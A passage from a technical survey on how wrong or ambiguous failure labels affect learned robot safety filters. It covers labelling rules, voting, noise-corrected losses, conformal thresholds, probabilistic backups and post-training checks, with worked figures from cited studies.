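In the bag experiment, Nakamura and colleagues labelled every frame after the start of a spill as a failure. If a sweet lands in view and then rolls behind the bag, the later frames therefore keep the failure label, whereas frame-by-frame labelling might miss the hidden sweet. The rule creates false alarms when the harm doesn't last. If an arm brushes a glass and the glass settles upright, every later image of the undamaged glass is labelled as a failure. The experiment used these labels with a safety backup, but it had no frame-by-frame version for comparison.

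The rule also makes a label depend on what happened earlier. A frame where a spilled sweet is hidden can look identical to one where no sweet has spilled but have the opposite label, so a classifier that sees only the current images can't fit both.

The opposite remedy is to require several failure frames in a row. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after three consecutive frames above its threshold. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark that checks simulated robots for safety violations, accepts a change in some readings only after it has lasted five frames (a quarter of a second) and reports forbidden contact only after 20 frames (one second). Both papers use these rules for monitoring, not for computing the margin in a safety backup.

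The table shows the results of applying these rules to the labeller's answers. When a rule requires three failure answers in a row, every frame in such a run gets the failure label.

| Labelling rule | False alarms in 100 safe frames | Misses in 100 frames of a lasting failure | Three-frame contact missed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each frame on its own | 4.8 | 44 | 8% |
| A failure marks all later frames | 80 | 0.8 | 8% |
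| Three in a row | 0.03 | 67 | 82% |
| Three in a row mark all later frames | 0.5 | 7.5 | 82% |

Marking all later frames as failures works when a careful person makes one mark per recording. It works very badly with an automatic labeller, because a single false alarm marks the rest of the recording as a failure. Combining this rule with the three-frame test works much better for lasting failures but still misses most brief ones. A reflection that lasts half a second would also pass the test.

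A tolerance for brief contact is riskier in a backup than in a monitor, because the safety policy optimises against it. If contact counts as a failure only after 20 consecutive frames, and the state includes the frame count, the backup will certify a plan that touches the object for 19 frames, breaks contact and then touches it again.

### Second opinions

Asking several annotators about the same image reduces random slips. How much it reduces each error depends on how the answers are combined. With three independent answers at the same error rates:

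| Label the image a failure if | Safe images flagged | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| any answer is "failure" | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| at least two are | 0.7% | 40.5% |
| all three are | 0.01% | 82% |

A majority vote removes most false alarms but hardly any misses, because the labeller identifies only slightly more than half of real failures. Labelling a failure whenever at least one vote is for failure removes most misses, but gives a false alarm rate above 8.1%, the rate at which the tree with an opponent loses every safe state.

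Voting can't remove errors that all annotators share. Suppose each annotator is wrong on 5% of images, including 2% where the view misleads everyone, and their other errors are independent. A majority vote of three is then still wrong on about 2.3%. For the misleading images, a different kind of evidence helps more than another annotator. Kim and colleagues used infrared to label the pan of wax and trained a safety backup on those labels. Later frames can also help, for example by showing the sweet when the arm lifts the bag away.

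Looking for suspect labels takes less work. The designer trains a classifier on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and removes labels that conflict with its confident predictions. This catches isolated errors of both kinds, but it also deletes rare failures. If the recordings contain only one example of a sweet stuck to the gripper, a classifier trained without that example will probably classify it as safe. Removing the label could then leave that kind of failure unmarked. Having a person review the suspect labels avoids this but takes more work.

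Some contradictions between labels can be detected without a second classifier. When a failure is irreversible, such as spilling sweets, a recording labeled "failure" and later "acceptable" must contain at least one wrong label. *TraCeS* also uses this fact. No published test appears to measure how voting or label removal affects a safety backup.

### Correcting the training loss

A designer who knows the labeller's error rates can correct for them during training. Let a be the share of safe images that the labeller flags and m the share of failures it misses. If a group of similar images has a true failure share u, the share with failure labels will be about

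w = a + (1 − a − m)u.

Ordinary training classifies the group as a failure when w is above one half. A *noise-corrected loss* does so when u is above one half, which happens when w exceeds (1 + a − m)/2.

Correcting the cutoff matters most when the labeller misses more than half of all failures. Qwen3-VL-32B missed 66.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of acceptable images as failures. Only about a third of the images in a group made up entirely of failures would have failure labels, so ordinary training would usually produce a model that classifies the group as safe. The corrected cutoff is 19.2%, between the 33.2% expected in a failure group and the 5.2% expected in a safe one.

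Giving failure labels more weight has a similar effect. If one failure label counts as much as W safe labels, the cutoff is 1/(1 + W). Nakamura and colleagues average the loss over safe images and failure images separately, which makes the cutoff equal to the share of images labeled as failures. With Qwen's error rates and real failures in 10% of images, that share is 8%.

The table assumes groups of 20 similar images and a classifier that fits each group separately.

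| Training | Cutoff | Safe groups flagged | Failure groups missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | almost none | 96% |
| Noise-corrected | 19.2% | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Separate averages | 8% | 28% | 0.3% |

Separate averages find nearly every failure group and don't require the error rates, but they flag more than a quarter of the safe groups. In the tree with two actions per state and no opponent, independent false alarms at that rate would remove 39% of the safe states. The bag experiment used this weighting in a safety backup, but with labels made by hand, so it doesn't show how well the weighting works with a poor labeller.

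The noise-corrected loss relies on the labeller's errors varying between similar images. If the labeller misses every image in a failure group, w is zero and no cutoff can find the group. Error rates can also differ between scenes. If reflections in a safe scene cause the labeller to report a failure 30% of the time, the scene would be classed as safe under the ordinary 50% cutoff but as a failure under the corrected one, so correcting for missed failures can create false alarms.

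Li and colleagues tested a method that learns a cost from comparisons between runs. In a navigation task, randomly flipping 5% of the comparisons raised the distance between the learned and true cost distributions from 16.8 to 24.5, and from 42.7 to 53.4 for a standard method. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) found a gradual decline in performance when either comparisons or safety labels were randomly flipped. Random flips are the favourable case for these methods, and neither study reports the effect on a safety backup.

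### When annotators disagree

All of these remedies assume that each image has a correct label. Some images don't, because people disagree about what counts as a failure or when it began. In those cases, adding annotators measures the disagreement more precisely but doesn't resolve it.

When people disagree about what counts as a failure, labelers need a written rule. Tabbara and colleagues count even a touch as a failure. In the block simulation, Nakamura and colleagues let the arm touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell. An image of the arm leaning on an upright block is therefore a failure under one rule and acceptable under the other, and averaging labels from both would produce a margin function that represents neither rule.

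The time of a failure is harder to label. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector to recognise when a general-purpose robot controller is failing at its task. Training needs only one label per run, success or failure, but judging how early the detector reacts also requires the time of each failure, which annotators marked by watching videos of failed runs. The time was clear if the robot broke something, but not if it froze and might have recovered, or if it kept missing a grasp until time ran out.

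The annotators were told to mark the moment they would take over to prevent a failure. In practice, in unclear cases, they marked a point a few seconds after the robot got stuck or after a few failed grasps. If a run looked fine but ran out of time, they marked its last frame. They didn't mark successful runs, even though those may also contain signs of trouble.

This rule is sensible for judging alerts, but it would be a poor source of margins for a safety backup, and *SAFE* doesn't use it for one. A person who would take over to prevent a failure believes the failure is still preventable. If the robot could also prevent it, the mark is a false alarm on a safe state. Marking a frozen arm is even worse, because the arm may be in the kind of resting state that the backup needs as a refuge, like the table in the bag example.

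*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a similar signal, asking people to stop a run when it becomes unsafe. Stopping the run prevents harm, but it also means no one learns whether the robot would have recovered.

At the other extreme, *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels every step of a run with the run's final outcome. This suits its detector, which learns to predict failure early. But if these labels were used as margins, they would mark even the first grasp of the bag as a failure in every run that later ended in a spill.

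### Four treatments of an unclear frame

Suppose the bag is tilted, the sweets have begun to move, and annotators disagree on whether this is a failure. They can label the frame a failure (−1), label it acceptable (+1), leave it out of the training data, or give it a graded margin. If six in ten annotators call it acceptable, a natural margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2.

In one version of the example, a clearly visible spill follows the frame ten steps later whatever the robot does. In the other, the robot can still tip the bag back and reach a resting state with value +1. The other margins are −1 at the spill and +1 everywhere else. The table gives the frame's value under the discounted backup of Fisac and colleagues. Nakamura and colleagues used the higher γ in their manipulation experiments.

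| Treatment | Doomed, γ = 0.9 | Doomed, γ = 0.9999 | Recovery possible, either γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Acceptable | +0.30 | −1.00 | +1 |
| Graded, +0.2 | +0.20 | −1.00 | +0.2 |
| Left out | depends on the classifier | −1.00 | depends on the classifier |

With γ = 0.9999, labeling an ambiguous frame "failure" rather than "acceptable" makes almost no difference if a spill is already unavoidable, because the later spill determines the value. If the robot can still recover, the "failure" label is wrong, and it also makes the value negative at up to 6,931 earlier steps from which every route passes through that frame. "Acceptable" is therefore the better label when γ is close to 1 and a later frame will show the failure clearly. With γ = 0.9, the spill is too far away to make the value negative, so "acceptable" gives the frame a positive value even when the spill is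 unavoidable.

The advice changes if the failure may already have happened and may soon be over. For example, a gripper may be so close to a glass that nobody can tell whether they touched, even from later frames. If they did touch, labelling the state acceptable leaves a real failure unmarked. Labelling it a failure avoids that error but risks a false alarm, which matters mainly if the robot has to pass through that state.

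A graded margin of +0.2 keeps a recoverable frame positive, but a filter that requires V > 0.4 will still reject it. If every route passes through the frame, the filter will also reject states up to 2,876 steps earlier at γ = 0.9999. Graded margins also need a suitable training loss. The loss that Nakamura and colleagues use pushes each group of identical images fully to one side, so a six-to-four vote wouldn't produce +0.2.

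Leaving a frame out of the training data avoids training the classifier on a doubtful label, but the backup still requires a margin for that frame. The classifier will predict one based on similar images, and it may be positive or negative.

In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) left unclear frames out of the labels for a mistake detector at a robot station that makes sandwiches. The station recorded when human operators took over because something went wrong. Since people react late, the team labelled frames as mistakes starting 1.5 seconds before each takeover, and left out the 3.5 seconds before that. Adding these labels to hand-made ones raised the detector's average precision, a score for catching mistakes with few false alarms, from 0.38 to 0.82. The share of mistakes it flagged before the operator reacted rose from 35% to 95%.

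That comparison also added training data, so it doesn't show how much leaving out the unclear frames contributed. The test labels also came from operators' takeovers, so the precision score measures agreement with operators' decisions to step in. Sa and colleagues didn't use a safety backup.

They also trained a graded score that can fall after a mistake and rise after a recovery. It measures progress, so it starts at about 0.23 in a typical successful run and ends at 1. It would make a bad margin function, because its minimum over a successful run would be the starting value.

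### Labels from demonstrations

Learning from safe demonstrations avoids the problem of unclear frames, because nobody has to label when a failure began. Yang and Sibai start with a simulated learner that pursues the task without regard for safety, and filter its actions with the constraint learned so far. They then train a network to output +1 on the learner's states and −1 on the expert's, and repeat both steps. States with a final score of at least δ count as unsafe. The approach builds on the multi-task method in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*.

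These labels fell furthest short of correct ones on the quadrotor, but even there they did far better than two other methods of labelling from demonstrations, iDBF and ROCBF. iDBF labels states as unsafe if they result from actions the expert was unlikely to take. ROCBF treats the edge of the region the expert visited as unsafe.

| Labels | Pendulum collisions | Quadrotor collisions | Quadrotor success |
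|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred constraint | 0.2% | 17.1% | 77.2% |
| Actions the expert avoids (iDBF) | 2.8% | 65.7% | 2.8% |
| Edge of the expert's region (ROCBF) | 5.0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Correct | 0.6% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

Yang and Sibai also compared the pendulum labels themselves by eye and found that the inferred labels were closest to the correct ones. The two simpler rules mislabelled many states that the expert had visited or passed near.

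The results depend heavily on δ. A short calculation shows what it controls. If the learner visits a kind of state A times and the expert B times, the score with the smallest squared error is (A − B)/(A + B). A score of at least δ therefore means that

A/B ≥ (1 + δ)/(1 − δ).

Yang and Sibai set the cutoff δ to 0.6 for the quadrotor and the robot that can stop at once, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum. By this formula, a state counts as unsafe if the learner visits it at least 4, 2.3 or 1.9 times as often as the expert, respectively. Raising δ reduces false alarms but increases missed failures. The score also depends on how much data the learner and the expert each contribute. Doubling the learner's data raises the score of a state that both visit equally often from 0 to 0.33, which is enough to make it count as unsafe at the pendulum's cutoff.

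Mistakes can compound, because the cutoff affects which states the learner visits in the next round. Yang and Sibai suggest trying several values of δ and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. But measuring collisions requires a definition of a collision, and the method is meant for cases where that is hard to specify. The study didn't use a safety backup.

### Which labels to check

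When there is time to check only some labels, their position matters more than the classifier's confidence in them. A false alarm does most damage at a bottleneck, and recordings known to be safe can help find one. Suppose V is negative for part of such a recording and then becomes positive. In the last negative frame, the robot had an action that led to a state with positive value, so the backup could make V negative there only if ℓ was negative. Since the recording is safe, that frame must be a false alarm, and it can be found with one check. If V stays negative to the end, the final frame is the one to check first. This holds for the exact backup, with or without the discount of Fisac and colleagues, although a neural network's own errors can obscure the pattern.

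Missed failures are easier to find by watching the safety policy than by checking random images, because the policy steers the robot toward states with high values. A designer can run the policy in the world model from many starting points and inspect where the robot ends up. The states where it comes to rest are worth checking first, because the backup never corrects a missed failure if the robot can stay in it.

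Thin failure regions are the next priority for rechecking. In the example of the drone and the cables, a 5% miss rate gave a row of 20 positions a 64% chance of at least one hole. Checking all 20 again with an independent 5% miss rate reduces this to 4.9%. The same number of checks on a thick barrier would often help less, because a drone that can't move sideways needs several holes in line to get through.

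Collecting more failures is an alternative to checking existing labels. Seo and colleagues trained filters for a simulated car on 1,000 expert runs, which never entered the unsafe set, plus up to 1,000 random ones. The table shows how the accuracy of the failure classifier and of an ordinary latent safety filter changed as random runs were added. The filter's figure is the average of its accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states.

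| Random runs | Failure classifier | Safety value function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 79% |
| 50 | 91% | 84% |
| 100 | 89% | 75% |
| 500 | 96% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

Results for the classifier and the filter rise and fall together, with small changes in the first accompanying larger ones in the second. But the extra runs also improved the world model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better labels.

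It also helps to keep some trusted labels out of training. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) selects safe runs from a larger collection, scoring them with comparisons between clips and certifying the selection with separate safe-or-unsafe labels. Flipping comparisons generally made the scores worse, although for one simulated walker, flipping 5% improved precision from 0.834 to 0.855. The flips never invalidated the certificate, because it didn't rely on the comparisons. When the scarce safe-or-unsafe labels were used to train a classifier instead, which tasks came out safe depended on which runs happened to have labels.

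However, a random check measures the average miss rate, and a single hole can be enough to make a filter fail. If a classifier recognises all 200 failures in a random sample, its miss rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the row of cables would have a 26% chance of at least one hole.

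## Remedies in the threshold, the backup and the trained filter

A designer can still deal with wrong labels that remain in the training data by choosing the filter's threshold more carefully, replacing the worst-margin backup with one that stores probabilities, or testing the finished filter and correcting it. Designers usually set thresholds, such as the 0.4 in the block simulation, by judgement, but *conformal calibration* sets them from data.

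### A cutoff from held-out failures

Suppose a filter gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses the action if the score is at or above a cutoff τ. The score could be −V at the next state or the output of a classifier. The designer sets aside n actions that are known to be unsafe and that played no part in training, and chooses an acceptable miss probability δ. The rule is to compute

k = δ(n + 1), rounded down,

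and to set τ to the kth smallest of the n scores. The filter then accepts a new unsafe action with probability at most δ.

The proof is a counting argument. If the new action comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts it only if it takes one of the lowest k places, which has probability k/(n + 1), at most δ. This bound holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores lead to a lower cutoff, so the filter refuses more safe actions.

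Mootz and colleagues used the rule with 598 held-out unsafe actions and δ = 2%. Since 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, k was 11 and their cutoff was the 11th smallest score. A 2% bound needs at least 49 held-out actions, because k is zero with fewer.

The 2% is an average over possible calibration sets. For one fixed set, the true rate follows a beta distribution (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*). With 598 actions and the 11th smallest score, the true rate exceeds 2% for about 35% of calibration sets and 2.8% for one in twenty.

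The counting argument also requires the old and new actions to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A deployed filter can easily break this condition. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, while a planner proposes actions that serve a goal. A safety policy violates the condition more severely because it steers toward states where V is too high.

Even when the condition holds, the bound applies only to a single decision. If each run contains 20 unsafe proposals and the filter accepts each proposal independently with probability 2%, it accepts at least one unsafe proposal in 33% of runs.

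Tabbara, Yang and Sibai therefore calibrate twice. They first lower V by a buffer based on how much V overestimated the safety the learned policy achieved. They then run the finished filter from new starting states and count the failures. In a simulated overtaking task, a filter built from five networks failed in 2 of 50 runs. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

The second stage is needed because the first changes which states the robot meets. The network with the largest buffer, and so the most cautious threshold for its own V, failed in 22% of runs, compared with 2% for the network with the smallest buffer. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the cautious threshold made the safety policy take over in states unlike those it had trained on. But a network needs a large buffer when its V is inaccurate, so a poor network could explain both its large buffer and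 its high failure rate.

### Wrong labels in the calibration set

Both studies calibrated with labels from a simulator, so the effect of wrong labels has to be worked out from the rule.

A false alarm in the calibration set is a safe action labelled unsafe. It usually gets a low score, so it ranks near the bottom and pushes the cutoff down. Among 598 actions, five such errors move the cutoff from the 11th lowest-scoring unsafe action to the 6th. Eleven errors, less than 2% of the set, can push it below every unsafe action. Calibration therefore tolerates false alarms only up to a share of about δ, and a stricter bound tolerates fewer.

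Automatic labels would far exceed that limit. In the experiment by Mootz and colleagues, 16.8% of the recorded actions were unsafe. With the error rates of the best vision-language labeller described earlier, about 30% of the actions labelled unsafe would actually be safe. The bound on accepted failures would still hold, but if these mislabelled actions were typical safe actions, the filter would refuse at least 94% of all safe actions, and the robot would hardly move.

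Missed failures are absent from the calibration set. If the labeller misses them at random, the set is merely smaller. But a classifier trained on the same kind of labels will tend to give low scores to the very failures that the labeller misses. Let m be the share of failures missed, and suppose the filter accepts all of them. The true acceptance rate can then reach

m + (1 − m)δ,

which is 11.8% for m = 10% and δ = 2%, although the calibration still reports 2%.

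Correct calibration labels can make up for faulty training labels. Mootz and colleagues trained all their classifiers on an early version of the labels that ignored contacts during a push and counted only those during the braking afterwards. Under the corrected labels, each calibrated filter still accepted only about 2% of unsafe actions. The faulty training may have made the filters refuse more actions, but they stayed within the bound. A designer with a few trustworthy labels should probably reserve them for calibration.

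### Calibrating the failure set

Calibration can also determine the size of the failure set. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify a failure by supplying an image of it while the robot is running. A network turns each image into a vector, and ℓ is minus the cosine similarity between the vectors of the current image and the user's image. A state counts as a failure if ℓ is at or below a cutoff. To set the cutoff, the team labels pairs of images that count as the same failure and applies the conformal rule to their similarity.

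In a simulated driving task, two images counted as the same failure if the car's positions were less than a chosen distance apart. With distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. The same trained V worked for all three distances, because subtracting a constant from ℓ subtracts the same constant from V. The calibration labels therefore control the failure set directly, and an annotator who consistently labels too many pairs as the same failure will enlarge it for every image a user supplies.

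The guarantee covers only ℓ. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same cutoff to V and assume that V's errors are small. At the 0.5 m setting, they calibrated ℓ to recognise 99.5% of failures, but the learned safety policy still entered the failure set from 7.6% of the starting states where safety was possible.

Calibration on recorded failures also can't cover dangers that nobody recorded. The method of Seo and colleagues, called UNISafe, adds unfamiliar situations to the failure set. Several networks predict the next latent, and the program measures how much they disagree. With u for the disagreement, ε for a cutoff and κ for a positive constant, the new margin is

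ℓ̃ = min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}.

ℓ̃ is negative if ℓ is negative or if u exceeds ε. Since ℓ̃ is never above ℓ, the safe set of the exact backup can shrink but cannot grow. The change closes a hole if the missed failure is unfamiliar, but it creates a false alarm wherever something unfamiliar is safe. It is unlikely to close a hole left by a mislabelled recording, because the networks have trained on that recording and will probably agree about what happens next.

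Seo and colleagues calibrate ε only on familiar recordings because they have no unfamiliar ones. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations but not missed dangers in unfamiliar ones. In a driving test where the recordings contained no failures, the learned V correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states to 85%.

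The block-pulling task mentioned earlier shows the tradeoff between missed failures and false alarms. The last two rows of the table use different measures of disagreement, and only the first of these measures separates a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness.

| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Succeeded safely | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
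| UNISafe, lack of knowledge only | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
| UNISafe, all disagreement | 18% | 28% | 54% | 51% |

In the third row, the failure rate is 10 percentage points lower than with the ordinary filter, but the share of unfinished runs is 7 points higher. In the last row, the failure rate falls by another 2 points and the share of unfinished runs rises by another 20.

### The price in refused actions

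How many safe actions a calibrated filter refuses depends on what information its latent keeps. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded unsafe transition must refuse at least the overlap described earlier, which is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. It refuses no more than that if it refuses only the cells containing unsafe transitions.

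Mootz and colleagues used the measure to compare three filter designs, all with the 2% calibration. In the first, the classifier read the latent of an ordinary world model. In the second, the safety labels also helped train the world model. The third added a separate encoder trained on the safety labels alone. A planner had to steer a ball through a simulated maze containing a block that only the camera could detect, and the ball braked whenever the filter rejected an action.

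| Design | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted | Accepted, if unsafe only because of the block | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate encoder, these rates fell to 6% and 1%.

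The fourth column shows that a filter can meet an average bound and still accept many unsafe actions of one kind. Each filter accepts about 2% of all unsafe actions, but the first accepts 15% of those that only the block makes unsafe. Its latent contains almost no information about the block. In all 600 pairs of scenes where moving the block made a safe push unsafe, this filter made the same decision for both scenes. The overall bound still holds because such actions are a small part of the total.

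A stricter bound increases the share of safe actions refused, and the increase is larger when the latent is poor. Tightening the bound from 2% to 0.2% raises that share from 30% to 67% for the ordinary world model, and from 16% to 28% for the separate encoder. These figures come from one maze and one world model. The overlap also depends on how finely the latent is divided, and for the separate encoder it ranges from 37% with 200 groups to about 53% with 50.

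False alarm labels can distort the overlap, because one wrong "unsafe" label makes a whole cell count toward it. The team sorted 96,000 transitions into 900 cells, or about 107 per cell. If the cells were equal in size and 1% of safe transitions were randomly mislabeled as unsafe, 66% of the clean cells would contain at least one false alarm. An overlap of 45% would then appear to be about 81%, and the designer might discard a good encoder.

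### Backups that store a probability

Changing the threshold leaves the minimum in the backup, so a confident false alarm at a bottleneck still rules out every state behind it. Some backups store the probability of failure in place of the worst margin. For a given policy, *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines

φ(s) = max{ 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise, average of φ over the next states }.

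φ is the probability of ever reaching a failure from s. If a gust carries the robot into a failure on 1% of attempts and the robot is otherwise safe, φ is 0.01. A worst-case backup that assumes the worst possible gust would give −1.

The same idea can handle doubtful labels. Let c(s) be the chance that s is a failure, as estimated from annotators' votes, for example, and let P(s) be the chance of staying safe. If each action has one outcome, then

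P(s) = [1 − c(s)] × maxₐ P(f(s, a)).

Suppose every route passes through one state with c = 0.3, and every other state is certainly safe. P is 0.7 at that state and at every state upstream. With a firm failure label, the undiscounted safety backup would give all of these states −1. A designer who requires P to exceed 0.6 keeps them, but has to accept a 30% chance that the robot is heading for a real failure. If the classifier wrongly assigns c = 1, P is 0 and these states are rejected, as they would be with a firm label.

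The formula also counts the same doubt again at every step. A resting state leads to itself, so P = (1 − c)P, and for any c above zero the only solution is P = 0. Even a 0.1% doubt eventually rules out the table where the robot could lay the bag. This is correct for a danger that recurs in every frame, but for a fixed doubt about a single label, P should stay at 0.999. Correcting this would require the program to record which doubts it has already counted.

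*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids endless resting by ending each run at a failure or a target. Its value function V is the probability that a given policy reaches the target before it fails. V is 0 at a failure, 1 at a target, and the average of V over the next states everywhere else. As long as every run eventually reaches a failure or a target, this equation has a single solution and needs no discount.

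They compared this probability version with the worst-case method of Li, Lee and colleagues on two tasks. One was a race between two drones. In the other, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had to hop past a 50 m mark despite random disturbances. They determined the correct answer for each test state by simulating 4,000 runs and checking whether at least 99% succeeded. At the standard thresholds, the probability version made fewer errors of both kinds, and on Hopper it raised almost no false alarms.

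That measure favours the probability version, because a worst-case method is meant to reject any state from which even one possible run fails. That bias doesn't explain why the worst-case method also accepted more bad states than the probability version. Fontanari and colleagues suggest that, on Hopper, the worst-case method may never have learned the worst disturbances.

They then trained a version on Hopper without the target, leaving the network to learn from failures alone. It rated every state unsafe, including the 23.6% of test states that were safe. The only fixed value in training was the 0 at failures, and nothing raised the other values. Castellano and colleagues had found the same all-unsafe solution and countered it with known-safe pairs. Here the target supplies the positive examples. These ratings may not be entirely wrong, because a robot that faces random disturbances forever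 will probably fall at some point, while the test counted only falls within 500 steps.

Target labels add a new source of error. A failure state that is not labelled as a failure takes its value from the states that follow it, but one mislabelled as the target gets the value 1 regardless of what follows, which raises the values of the states that lead to it.

Fontanari and colleagues also used their V as a filter that switched to a cautious policy whenever the predicted chance of success fell below 99%. The filter raised the success rate from 90.8% to 97.2%, still short of 99%. They attribute the gap to the task controller, which reached states unlike those in the training data.

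### Checks on the trained filter

Running the learned safety policy can expose mistakes in the learned value function V. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) simulate the policy from many starting states and set the new threshold to the highest learned value among the starts that led to failure. If the simulations covered every possible start, every state with a value above the threshold would be safe, because the policy would keep the robot safe from there.

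A program can't test every state, so it draws N random states above the current threshold, raises the threshold to the highest value that failed, and repeats until a round has no failures. With confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the remaining states is then doomed, provided that

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

For ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, Lin and Bansal needed 75,683 states per round.

When one threshold covers the whole state space, the region with the worst errors sets it for all the others. In a collision-avoidance problem with three cars and nine state dimensions, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. In a simpler problem with a deliberately undertrained network, Lin and Bansal sorted the states into ten groups by predicted error and corrected each group separately, which enlarged the resulting safe set by 35%. For a well-trained network, the threshold was slightly below zero,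 so the check restored some states that the network had wrongly ruled out.

The simulated runs correct errors in V, but the ℓ used to train V also determines whether a run counts as a failure. A run through a hole in the failure set therefore counts as safe, and adding more runs doesn't change this. A false alarm can do more damage here than in training. Suppose the network has smoothed over a false alarm and gives V = 0.9 to a state whose run crosses it. The check counts that run as a failure, raises the threshold to 0.9 and discards every state with a lower value, anywhere in the state space. The run-by-run certificate of Tabbara, Yang and Sibai also relies on the failure function used to train V.

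A person could judge the runs instead. With ε = 1% and β = 5%, the formula requires 800 runs per round. Judging them would take about an hour and a half at the hand-labelling rate in the bag experiment, which was seven seconds per recording. The person would be watching the world model's predictions, so they would still miss any spill that the model fails to predict.

Testing random states is an inefficient way to find rare mistakes. *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* searches for unsafe states that its classifier accepts, adds them to the training data with the correct label, retrains, and repeats. It also shifts the classifier's threshold to favour false alarms. Across six simulated systems, the share of states wrongly accepted was at most 0.33% before this tuning and at most 0.15% after it. The labels for the new examples came from a simulator or a program that checks the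 system's equations, both of which used an exact definition of failure. For spilled sweets, a person or an extra sensor would have to supply the labels. If the failure classifier supplied them, the search could find states where V disagrees with ℓ, but not mistakes in ℓ itself.

The threshold can also adapt while the robot is running. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, call their version ACoFi. After each step, the program recomputes the value of the last action from ℓ and from V at the state the robot actually reached. It keeps a list of how much the original estimates were too high, and adds a buffer to the threshold so that a share αₜ of the past overestimates exceeds it. A new overestimate larger than the buffer counts as an error, and the update is

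αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errorₜ),

where errorₜ is 1 or 0. With α = 20% and λ = 0.05, an error lowers αₜ by 4 percentage points, which enlarges the buffer, and a step without an error raises it by 1 point. The rates balance when one step in five is an error. This works without exchangeable data. If αₜ starts at 20%, the error rate over 1,000 steps is within 1.7 percentage points of the target.

In a simulated driving task with obstacles, the car spent 140 of 1,000 steps below the required value of V with a fixed threshold, and 36 with ACoFi at α = 20%. It reached about 1.2 goals per run with either method, compared with 5.9 without a filter. The step counts use the learned V, so they don't show how many collisions ACoFi prevented.

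Huriot and colleagues trained V on true distances to obstacles, so they didn't test wrong labels either. Their method would not detect a failure that the classifier misses every time. For example, when the delivery robot rests against a glass door that its classifier doesn't recognise, the predicted value is +1 and the value computed at the next step is also +1, so the method measures no error. With αₜ starting at 20%, the buffer falls to zero after at most 81 such steps, or about five seconds at 15 frames per second, while the robot is still against the glass.
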